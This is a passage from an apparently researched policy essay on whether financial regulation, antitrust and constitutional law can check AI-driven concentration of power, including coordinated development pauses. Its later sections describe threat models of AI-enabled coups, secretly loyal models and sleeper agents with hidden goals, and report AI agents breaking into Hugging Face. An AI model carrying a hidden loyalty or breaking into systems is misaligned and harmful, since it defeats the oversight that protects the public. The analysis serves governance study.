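The law was weaker on what triggered action and which harms counted. Finn testified that Congress had given OTS its powers mainly to protect the savings bank and its depositors, and that OTS had never had authority over risks to the financial system. The deregulation of derivatives, which include swaps, had barred state insurance supervisors from filling the gap, according to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (2011). Federal law therefore prevented the states from regulating swaps but did not provide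 any federal regulation instead.

Congress's commission on the crisis judged OTS more harshly than Finn did. It concluded that OTS had failed to use its authority and had not understood that it was responsible for the entire company, including Financial Products. Finn's testimony partly supports this, because it describes how OTS had repeatedly reviewed AIG's businesses since 2004, including Financial Products, and criticized what it found. In Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight*, the agency's acting director, Scott Polakoff, accepts "some responsibility and accountability".

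The remedies were also mild and late. OTS reported weaknesses at Financial Products to AIG's board in March 2006, three months after the decision to stop selling the swaps. In early 2007 it recommended that AIG reconsider the assumptions in its financial models, which until June showed only a remote chance of loss even in the worst case. It lowered AIG's rating in March 2008. OTS also sent the board a letter warning of "a material weakness" in management's oversight of how the unit valued its swaps (Claims Journal, 2008). OTS did take formal enforcement action in June 2007, but against the savings bank over its home loans.

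The independence of the enforcer, OTS, was doubtful too. The commission found that AIG had, in effect, selected a weak regulator. OTS also depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, so it had a reason not to drive them away.

AIG thus fell into several kinds of gap. No federal rule covered the swaps, a federal rule kept the states from acting, and OTS made poor use of the powers it had. Many other regulators supervised parts of the group, and from 2006 OTS held a yearly meeting with some of them, but nobody took effective responsibility for the danger AIG posed to the financial system, much as Buzbee's argument would predict.

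Legal coverage helps only if the supervisor recognizes the danger. Closing the gap in the regulation of swaps might not have saved AIG, because its regulated insurance companies also lent out securities in return for cash. They had to repay or renew most of that cash about every two weeks, but they invested much of it in longer-term mortgage securities, which then lost value. This business reached $90 billion and put great strain on AIG's cash. The insurers' regulators had approved the agreements under which it operated.

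### The council that Congress created afterwards

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) wanted Congress to create a single regulator for risks to the whole financial system. In 2010 Congress instead created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that looks for such risks, including gaps in oversight between their agencies. The treasury secretary chairs the council, which has ten voting and five nonvoting members.

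The council's strongest regular power is to place a large financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. This takes a two-thirds vote that includes the treasury secretary. The council has used the power on AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a court ruled that the council had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not considered the costs to the company. The council had released the other three by October 2018. The Federal Reserve never finished the stricter standards planned for these companies, so none of the four had to meet them.

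Designation may still have done some good. GE Capital shed $272 billion in assets and cut its use of short-term funding by 86 percent before the council released it. Prudential, however, had grown by the time the council decided it was no longer a threat.

There is no public record of the council starting the process for any company since 2014. The Congressional Research Service offers three possible explanations: no such company is dangerous any more, the members doubt that designation works, or designation has become politically impossible. The Service finds several reasons to believe the last. The council's committee on designations was supposed to meet every quarter but did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, according to the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies*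 (2026). The inspectors saw no failure of duty, because other committees were watching for risks and there was no company to consider. They suggested changing the committee's charter.

The threshold for designation has also moved with each administration. In 2019 the council made designation a last resort and required a cost-benefit analysis. It dropped both requirements in 2023. In March 2026 it proposed to prioritize regulating risky activities again (Financial Stability Oversight Council, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, 2026). The proposal would restore the cost-benefit analysis and an estimate of how likely a company is to get into serious trouble, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other advocacy groups, objects that this would make it harder to designate dangerous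 companies. The council had not finalized the change by mid-July.

The council can usually only recommend action. It has used its formal procedure for proposing new rules to an agency once, in 2012, when it proposed that the SEC reform money market funds, which many investors treat almost like bank accounts. Most of the SEC's commissioners had reportedly refused to support reforms, but the SEC adopted some in 2014. Those reforms did not prevent a run in March 2020, when investors withdrew about 30 percent of the money in one class of these funds within two weeks.

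The council's routine recommendations are often vague. GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) examined 164 of them from 2015 to 2022 and found that 55 percent did not specify who should act and only 7 percent included a date or timeline. GAO again advised Congress to consider aligning the council's powers with its mission.

The bank failures of 2023 show that regulators can notice a risk without reducing it. The council and its committees discussed rising interest rates at 12 meetings between June 2022 and January 2023. Its 2022 annual report recommended that supervisors make sure banks were managing the risk. Regulators took no public action before the spring of 2023, when three of the four largest bank failures in American history occurred, largely because of interest rates.

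The Congressional Research Service also describes a more favorable view, that the council costs little, has made regulators pay more attention to the system as a whole, and would be ready to coordinate a response to the next crisis. Nobody can know how many problems its discussions have prevented. But the council's record suggests that a body with a duty to look for gaps may do little to close them if it cannot require anyone to act. This also matters for proposals to create a similar council for AI.

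In July 2026 the council heard from its AI working group and discussed AI's effects on the labor market, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Its budget for fiscal 2027 is $9.3 million, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory Reform* (2026). The council could warn Congress if layoffs threatened to cause widespread loan defaults. But it can designate only companies that mainly do financial business, which excludes the typical AI developer, and job losses fall within its mission only if they endanger the financial system.

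## Antitrust law and the market power of AI companies

If any existing law covers power concentration, it is probably antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law. Authorities can use it against companies in almost any industry, including AI developers, and US authorities have used it to break up Standard Oil and AT&T. But its rules mainly concern how a company gets and uses power in a market, and an AI company could become extremely powerful without breaking them.

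### How competition law works

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to monopolize a market. A plaintiff must first define the market, often by asking whether customers would switch to other products if the price rose by about 5 percent. The plaintiff must then show that the company has monopoly power, meaning that it can raise prices or exclude rivals. A lasting market share above two-thirds is often enough, while a share below half rarely is. Finally, the plaintiff must show that the company gained or kept this power by excluding rivals. A company that owes its monopoly to a better product, business skill or luck does not violate the Act, as the Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Grinnell* in 1966.

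A company that sold 80 percent of the AI agents that schedule operations in hospitals could lawfully keep its monopoly, and even charge monopoly prices, if it won the market because its agents made half as many mistakes as its rivals' did. If it won by paying the makers of hospital software to block rival agents, a court could stop the payments or, in an extreme case, break up the company. Judges tolerate lawful monopolies because the hope of winning one gives companies a reason to improve their products. Google relies on this principle in its appeal against a ruling that it monopolized internet search, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

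Merger control lets the authorities act earlier, on a prediction of harm. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and companies that plan a large one must notify the government and wait before completing it. But merger control does not apply to a company that grows without buying others, however large it becomes.

The European Union allows a company to become dominant but forbids it from abusing that position. Dominance is easier to prove than monopoly is under American law, since EU courts presume it at a market share of 50 percent. Abuse can include charging unfair prices, which American law generally allows. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue without first going to court.

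Legislators wrote the EU's Digital Markets Act so that the Commission would not have to prove abuse case by case. The act binds "gatekeepers", companies that run important platform services such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. A company normally qualifies if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company has €7.5 billion in yearly European revenue or a market value of €75 billion. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above rivals' products. The act's list of services does not mention chatbots, though the Commission could try to classify one as a search engine or a virtual assistant.

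### An AI company that breaks no rules

Imagine a developer whose agents run admissions at 70 percent of a country's hospitals, decide loans at half of its banks and process returns for its tax office. The developer bought no rivals and signed no exclusive contracts. Its agents are simply better than anyone else's, and a customer would need two years to replace them. American antitrust law answers the six questions about coverage as follows:

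1. *Whom does the law bind?* It binds the developer, like any other company. It does not bind the tax office, because the Sherman Act does not apply to the federal government.
2. *What triggers it?* Nothing does yet, because the developer has not excluded anyone.
3. *Does the law recognize the harm?* It recognizes higher prices, worse products and slower innovation. It has no category for a tax office that dares not challenge its supplier.
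4. *What remedy follows?* Without a violation, there is none. After a violation, a court can ban the conduct, order the company to share data or make it sell part of its business.
5. *Does the remedy come in time?* Large cases have taken about five years to reach a remedy, before appeals.
6. *Who enforces the law?* The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and injured customers can all sue.

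Antitrust law's range of enforcers is a real strength. President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the Justice Department also answers to the president, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs do not. California's safety act, by contrast, depends on a single enforcer. Antitrust law's main weakness is the missing trigger, which would remain a problem even if all these enforcers wanted to act.

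Antitrust law assesses market power one market at a time, so it can miss power that a company holds across many markets. An AI developer with 30 percent of the business in each of 12 industries would probably have a monopoly in none of them, but it could still be the company that would be riskiest for a government to offend.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this kind of power "private governance". A company has it when its contracts and technical choices set terms that the people affected can hardly negotiate. Marciniak thinks the danger to human rights is greatest when people need the service, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. The imaginary developer could meet all four conditions without violating antitrust law. Marciniak concludes that competition enforcement is necessary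 but not sufficient, and also recommends measures such as public research capacity and a stronger voice for workers.

### Powers that need no violation

In some countries, regulators can remedy market power even when no company has broken the law. In the United Kingdom, for example, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market. If it finds that features of the market harm competition, it can order changes, including the sale of part of a company.

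In 2009, the CMA's predecessor ordered the airport operator BAA to sell three of its seven British airports, which included London's three largest, after finding that common ownership prevented the airports from competing. BAA had acquired its position lawfully when the government privatized the airports in 1987. It fought the order in court and completed the last sale in 2013, six years after the investigation began.

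Germany adopted a similar power in November 2023. After studying an industry, the country's competition authority can now order remedies for a serious and lasting disruption of competition without proving that a company broke the law. It can break up a dominant company as a last resort. Since 2021 it has also been able to impose special rules on companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets", which partly solves the problem of a company that is powerful in many industries but dominant in few.

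These powers are the best examples of how competition law can reach power gained lawfully. The imaginary developer would be an obvious candidate for a British investigation, since customers who need two years to switch cannot easily turn to a rival. But the CMA would have to find harm to competition, and a remedy that lowered prices might leave the tax office just as dependent on the developer. An order would mainly change the developer's business in Britain, and no worldwide competition treaty obliges other countries to do the same.

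The authorities have also made little use of these powers on AI. The CMA investigated cloud computing, on which AI developers depend, from October 2023 to July 2025. It found that competition was not working well, but instead of ordering remedies, it recommended considering a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft under a 2024 law that allows it to write rules for individual companies with entrenched market power. The CMA applied that law to Google's search business in October 2025, including Google's AI-written summaries but not its Gemini assistant.

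The United States has no equivalent to the British and German laws. In 1972 Senator Philip Hart proposed a law to break up concentrated industries without proof of wrongdoing, but Congress never passed it. An American who defends narrow safety duties for AI developers can therefore cite Britain and Germany as models for reform, but not as evidence that American law already covers the risk.

### What enforcers have done about AI

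The large cloud companies have invested heavily in AI developers, and competition authorities have studied these partnerships. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers and could give the investors sensitive information about developers that also compete with them. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

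The UK's Competition and Markets Authority took 15 months to decide that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of its policy. It also declined to pursue investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Merger law treats control as something one company acquires from another, so it is poorly suited to a developer that depends on an investor's computers and money but stays legally independent.

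ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming that it had undermined OpenAI by forcing the company to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the users' claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

The main American antitrust cases against technology companies began before the current AI boom or concern older products, but they are still the best guide to what a case against an AI developer would involve.

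| Defendant | Suit filed | Decision on the alleged monopoly | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (search) | October 2020 | August 2024: Google broke the law | In September 2025 the judge restricted its contracts but let it keep its Chrome browser; both sides appealed |
| Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 | April 2025: Google broke the law | The judge ordered changes in conduct but refused a breakup |
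| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025: Meta won | The FTC appealed |
| Amazon | September 2023 | None yet | Trial still ahead |
| Apple | March 2024 | None yet | Trial still ahead |

The government has failed in all three of its attempts to break up a large technology company, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* notes. It did win other remedies, and these can protect competition in newer markets such as AI. In the search case, the judge banned exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine, to keep Google from using the same methods to dominate AI chatbots.

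In July 2026, enforcers seeking stronger remedies asked the appeals court to reverse the decision that let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states warned that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google and the Justice Department asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as December 9, more than six years after the suit began (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

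The search case took 59 months to reach a remedy, and AI changes much faster than that. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the evaluation organization METR has found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that rate held for 59 months, AI systems would go from completing one-minute tasks when a suit was filed to completing tasks that take a person more than 11 weeks of full-time work when the judge ordered a remedy.

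An antitrust case can also fail because the market changes before the ruling. Meta won largely because the judge required proof that it had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and by then it was competing with TikTok and YouTube. That may be a good result if new competitors remove a company's power. ITIF (2025), a technology and innovation think tank, similarly argued against early antitrust action on AI, saying it was too soon to assume that AI would make markets more concentrated. But an AI company could use temporary dominance to make itself permanently indispensable, and later competition would not undo that.

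Competition authorities can sometimes move quickly. In late 2025, Meta was about to bar rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority widened an existing case in November to cover the ban, and a month later ordered Meta to suspend it before it took full effect. The temporary order worked because Meta was excluding rivals in an obvious way, and it would not have helped against a chatbot that users simply preferred.

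Merger investigations are also faster, and several involve suppliers to AI developers. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that the US Justice Department is looking into a plan by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Developers use Hugging Face to share open models, and they might become more dependent on Nvidia's chips if Nvidia owned it. The FTC is also reportedly investigating the chip designer Arm. Bologa cites the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who argue that market power in AI raises the price of AI and lowers the wages of the workers it displaces.

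The European Commission almost lacked authority to review the Hugging Face deal. It normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU revenue, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about $150 million a year. Nvidia is already challenging the Commission's review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai, which was also below the threshold, and a court was due to rule in mid-December 2026. An important AI company may have very little revenue when it is bought, so revenue thresholds can miss acquisitions that later matter a lot.

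### Whether antitrust law may pursue political power

Senator John Sherman, for whom the Sherman Act is named, told the Senate in 1890 that a country unwilling to accept a king should not accept one over the production and sale of necessities. Congress tightened merger law in 1950 partly because its members believed that concentrated German industry had helped Hitler take power. In this democratic tradition, antitrust law should limit private power even when customers are satisfied. Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, defended this view in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979).

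By then, American courts were moving the other way. Robert Bork argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that the only legitimate goal of antitrust law was consumer welfare, which judges have mostly measured by prices, output, quality and innovation. Under this standard, a company's influence over a government matters only if it also harms competition. A merger that made software 4 percent cheaper would probably be lawful even if it left two companies running most government offices.

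Supporters of the consumer welfare standard fear that broader aims give enforcers too much discretion. In 1966 the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had only 7.5 percent of local sales, partly to protect small shops. Justice Potter Stewart complained in dissent that the only consistent rule in such cases was that the government always won. If judges also had to weigh political power, they would have no agreed way to measure it, and companies would struggle to predict what was legal.

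Enforcers can also misuse their discretion. In 1971 President Nixon discussed threatening the three national television networks with an antitrust suit to influence their coverage. In 2025 the FTC approved a merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that they would not coordinate to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. Supporters said the condition protected against collusion, while critics called it political interference. Such misuse is especially dangerous when the risk is concentration of power, because a president who wanted control over AI could use a broad antitrust law to punish developers that refused to cooperate.

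But the consumer welfare standard does not prevent this kind of abuse, since Nixon could threaten the networks with ordinary economic claims. Clear rules would do more to limit enforcers' discretion. In their 2023 guidelines, for example, the Justice Department and the FTC presume that a merger is harmful if it gives a company more than 30 percent of an already concentrated market. A legislature could choose such limits for political reasons and leave enforcers only to calculate whether a company exceeds them. It could set a similar limit on how much of a government's essential computing one company may supply.

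The political tradition is most useful as an argument for stricter economic rules. If no company controls more than a third of any AI market, none is likely to control the state. Antitrust law would do much less to stop company leaders from using AI to seize political power, since they might need only one model and a few accomplices.

### When competition and safety conflict

Competition can make AI more dangerous. If a developer spends an extra four months testing a model, a rival may release its own first and win the customers. Each developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do so alone. They could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law makes such an agreement difficult.

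Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead explains that a promise by several developers to stop building and selling better models looks very much like an agreement of this kind.

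The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on how the developers design it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models. There may be no agreement to prosecute if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a court could hold a contract to pause together illegal per se. Felstead considers it safer for each developer to contract separately with the same auditor, but one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product. Verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective but also make the agreement easier to prove in court.

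Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided, in the Sherman Act, that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers. But a company that relied on that leniency would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

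This problem became urgent in 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that more than 1,100 people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

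Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the most prominent proposal in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly building their own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
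- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, another OpenAI executive confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

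On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Their complaint relied on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. It did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. It treated Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If a court accepted that reasoning, a developer would take a legal risk just by asking in public whether a safety agreement was lawful.

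Federal officials were unsympathetic. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. Administration officials later called the proposed exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. At the end of September, the White House reached an accord with the leading companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

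Critics outside the government distrusted the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. An agreement among four companies about how fast AI should advance would itself concentrate power, even if all four were sincere.

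Most antitrust experts seem to want a compromise. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published anonymous answers from experts across the political spectrum in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Hardly any wanted Congress to pass an antitrust exemption, but many wanted the authorities to explain which kinds of cooperation they would allow. One expert recalled a "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because enforcers might then start weighing other social goals too. Bork's followers have the same worry about giving enforcers discretion to consider political power.

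Guidance tells companies what the Justice Department and the FTC intend to do, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers. An exemption from Congress could protect companies from any of them. In Lawfare in March 2026, Felstead suggested that Congress could model one on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Such an exemption would cover an exchange of test results more naturally than an agreement to delay products.

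Congress could also impose the pause itself. Felstead notes that if a statute required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei moved toward this approach in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A mandate would also let elected legislators decide how much to slow down, whereas an exemption would leave that decision to the companies. A mandate is probably the better solution, though passing one would be much harder than issuing guidance.

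### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Ferguson also complained that safety regulations are "barriers to entry" that protect established companies. Tests and reports that cost $10 million a year would take 10 percent of revenue from a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.05 percent from one that earns $20 billion. The smaller company might give up or sell itself to the larger one. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, complains instead that official interest in extreme risks brought governments closer to the industry, mostly through voluntary efforts.

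There is some evidence from privacy law that regulation can make a market more concentrated. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that provide websites with advertising, analytics and similar services after the EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites used about 15 percent fewer of these providers, and the market was about 17 percent more concentrated, with Google among the companies that gained. But that law applied to companies of every size.

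AI safety laws mostly do not keep new companies out of the market. California's SB 53, for example, places only some lighter duties on frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, so it probably does little to deter newcomers. Amodei made this point in a post that the newsletter The Code reproduced, though he overstated it slightly by saying that the law completely exempts companies below that threshold. A company approaching $500 million might face a sudden rise in costs, but it could afford them by then.

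Limits on the pace of development could affect competition much more than reporting duties would, and their effect depends on how they are designed. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If a rule halves the speed of both, the follower will need a year to reach the leader's current position, so the leader keeps its advantage for longer. If the rule slows only the most capable models, the follower catches up. Amodei says that Anthropic prefers the second design, which would work against its commercial interest while it is ahead. But a newcomer that caught up would face the same limit, and no company could gain a large lead by building a much more capable model. Competition authorities could estimate whom such a rule would favor before it took effect.

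## Constitutional checks and AI-enabled seizures of power

Antitrust law would do little to stop a president or a general from using AI to take over a country, but constitutions exist partly to prevent that. They divide power so that no one person can make the laws, enforce them and judge disputes about them, and they give citizens rights that officials must respect. Defenders of narrow safety duties can therefore argue that constitutional law already addresses the political side of power concentration. But constitutional checks have always worked under practical conditions that AI could change.

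### What checks and balances rely on

A leader who wants to break the law needs people who will help. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted the decree down within three hours. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, various commanders refused orders during the crisis, which probably prevented something worse. Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, worries that AI systems that obey every order would remove this protection.

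Governments also lack the staff to watch or prosecute everyone. In 1989 East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in a country of 16 million, and still needed a large network of informants. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) reports that 20 people using the US military's Project Maven, which analyzes video with AI, can do work that once took 2,000. With the same gain in efficiency, the secret police would have needed about 910 employees.

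Finally, courts and legislatures need time to act. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. The ruling came soon enough because the owners could still take their mills back. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, imagines a faster case. A military AI detects a foreign intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables the intruder's air defenses within three minutes. The president learns about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn about it from CNN.

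### Five ways AI could enlarge presidential power

Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could give American presidents much more power, and argues that all of them "fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine".

Presidents draw emergency powers from their constitutional role as commander in chief and from statutes in which Congress delegates power to them. More than 40 declared national emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein spoke in October 2025. Courts usually defer to the president in an emergency, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports and the internment of Japanese Americans. Most past emergencies ended, but AI could let foreign adversaries attack banks and power grids continually, which would give presidents a permanent reason to keep their extra powers.

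Officials cannot pursue every violation of the law, so they choose which ones to pursue. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985 that courts should generally not review decisions not to enforce a law, partly because agencies have limited resources. AI might make perfect enforcement possible, with an agency detecting every violation and starting a case against every violator. The Constitution tells the president to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed", and a president could argue that this permits perfect enforcement or even requires it. But legislators often set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases. Suppose drivers in a city break the speed limit 2 million times a year, and the police issue 10,000 fines of $150 each. If cameras and AI caught every violation, total fines would rise from $1.5 million to $300 million without any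 change in the law.

*Information dominance.* The First Amendment limits the government's power over other people's speech but not how much the government itself may say. Staff and money have limited that until now, but AI could let the government write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. Rozenshtein imagines a president who responds to a scandal by sending a worried parent fake local crime statistics and telling a law student next door that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt.

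Courts and Congress already struggle to oversee military and intelligence work because so much of it is secret. AI adds a second obstacle, since even its designers cannot fully explain its decisions. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this combination the "double black box".

Under the "unitary executive" theory, which the Supreme Court increasingly accepts, the president must control the whole executive branch. In practice, no president could supervise its nearly 3 million employees, who can delay or quietly resist orders. In 2025 the Trump administration used an AI model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. Rozenshtein thinks a president could go much further by training a model on the president's speeches and orders. The model could then check every government memo against the president's likely opinion,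 even on subjects the president had never considered, such as organic food labels.

Rozenshtein's legal claim is most convincing for the last two mechanisms. The others face more resistance than the lecture suggests. A criminal conviction at trial still requires jurors, whom the president cannot automate, though most defendants plead guilty. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorized propaganda, and in 2015 GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule by hiding its role in social media messages. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a statute on economic emergencies did not authorize President Trump's tariffs, but the government had already been collecting them for about a year.

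### Coups that need few accomplices

The five mechanisms would enlarge the power of a president who stays within the law as courts now read it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals with people who break it. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three risk factors:

- *Singular loyalty.* A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. For example, an army might hurry to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first if they conflict.
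- *Secret loyalty.* Someone could train a model to behave normally while covertly serving one person. The head of an AI company might order AI engineers to build this loyalty into the next model, which would then build it into its successors. If an army later used one of those models, the company's head could secretly control its weapons.
- *Exclusive access.* A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack military equipment or design new weapons.

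No one has carried out such a coup, and Forethought acknowledges that all three risks depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. The first two also require governments or armies to put AI in important positions. But researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", models whose real goals stay hidden until they can act on them. Forethought thinks careful testing before military use might still miss a secret loyalty, especially if the developer is technically far ahead of those who check its work.

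Forethought's proposed safeguards would need action from three groups:

| Who would have to act | Main proposals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Train models to refuse to help with coups; audit them for secret loyalties; secure them even against senior executives; share capabilities with several independent groups | The executives who approve these measures may be the people who need restraining |
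| Governments | Buy military AI from several suppliers; keep government AI out of party politics; let no one person command enough military AI for a coup | A leader who wants a coup may cancel the rules first |
| Legislatures | Require developers to take these measures; gain the technical expertise to oversee them | Presidents can veto limits on their own power |

In response to the last two weaknesses, Forethought argues that safeguards can make a coup look too difficult to attempt, so a leader never starts to remove them. This seems plausible for an opportunist, but less so for a leader who already plans to seize power.

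Forethought's 2026 proposals focus on how governments use AI. Autonomous weapons in the United States are subject only to a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time, and no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. Congress could limit how much autonomous force one person may command, or require several people to authorize its use. It could also make agencies keep logs of what their AI systems do, have software report suspicious behavior to oversight bodies, and let whistleblowers in secret programs speak to Congress. Forethought thinks such rules have a realistic chance because members can add them to the defense and intelligence bills that Congress must pass every year.

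AI might make some oversight easier, because an AI agent usually leaves written records that another system can search, while an official can keep a plan private. Forethought also supports "law-following AI", which would refuse unlawful orders much as the South Korean commanders did. Someone would have to decide which laws the system must follow and how certain it must be that an order is illegal. Law-following AI would also offer little protection against Rozenshtein's mechanisms, because it would carry out total enforcement if current law permitted it.

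### Why the Constitution mostly does not bind companies

A company executive who trains a secretly loyal model is not a government official, so most of the Constitution does not apply. In 1883 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in inns, theaters and public transport, holding that the Fourteenth Amendment restricted states rather than private businesses. This rule, called the state action doctrine, has a few exceptions. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids anyone to hold slaves, and in 1946 the Court applied the First Amendment to an Alabama town owned by a shipbuilding company.

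Market dominance alone does not make a company part of the state. In 1974 the Court held that a private electricity company could cut off a customer without the notice and hearing that a public agency would have to give, even if the state had given the company a monopoly. In the earlier example of a developer whose agents decide bank loans and process tax returns, the Constitution would almost certainly not apply to the loan decisions. It might apply to the tax work, because the Court has held that a private doctor hired to treat state prisoners was acting for the state.

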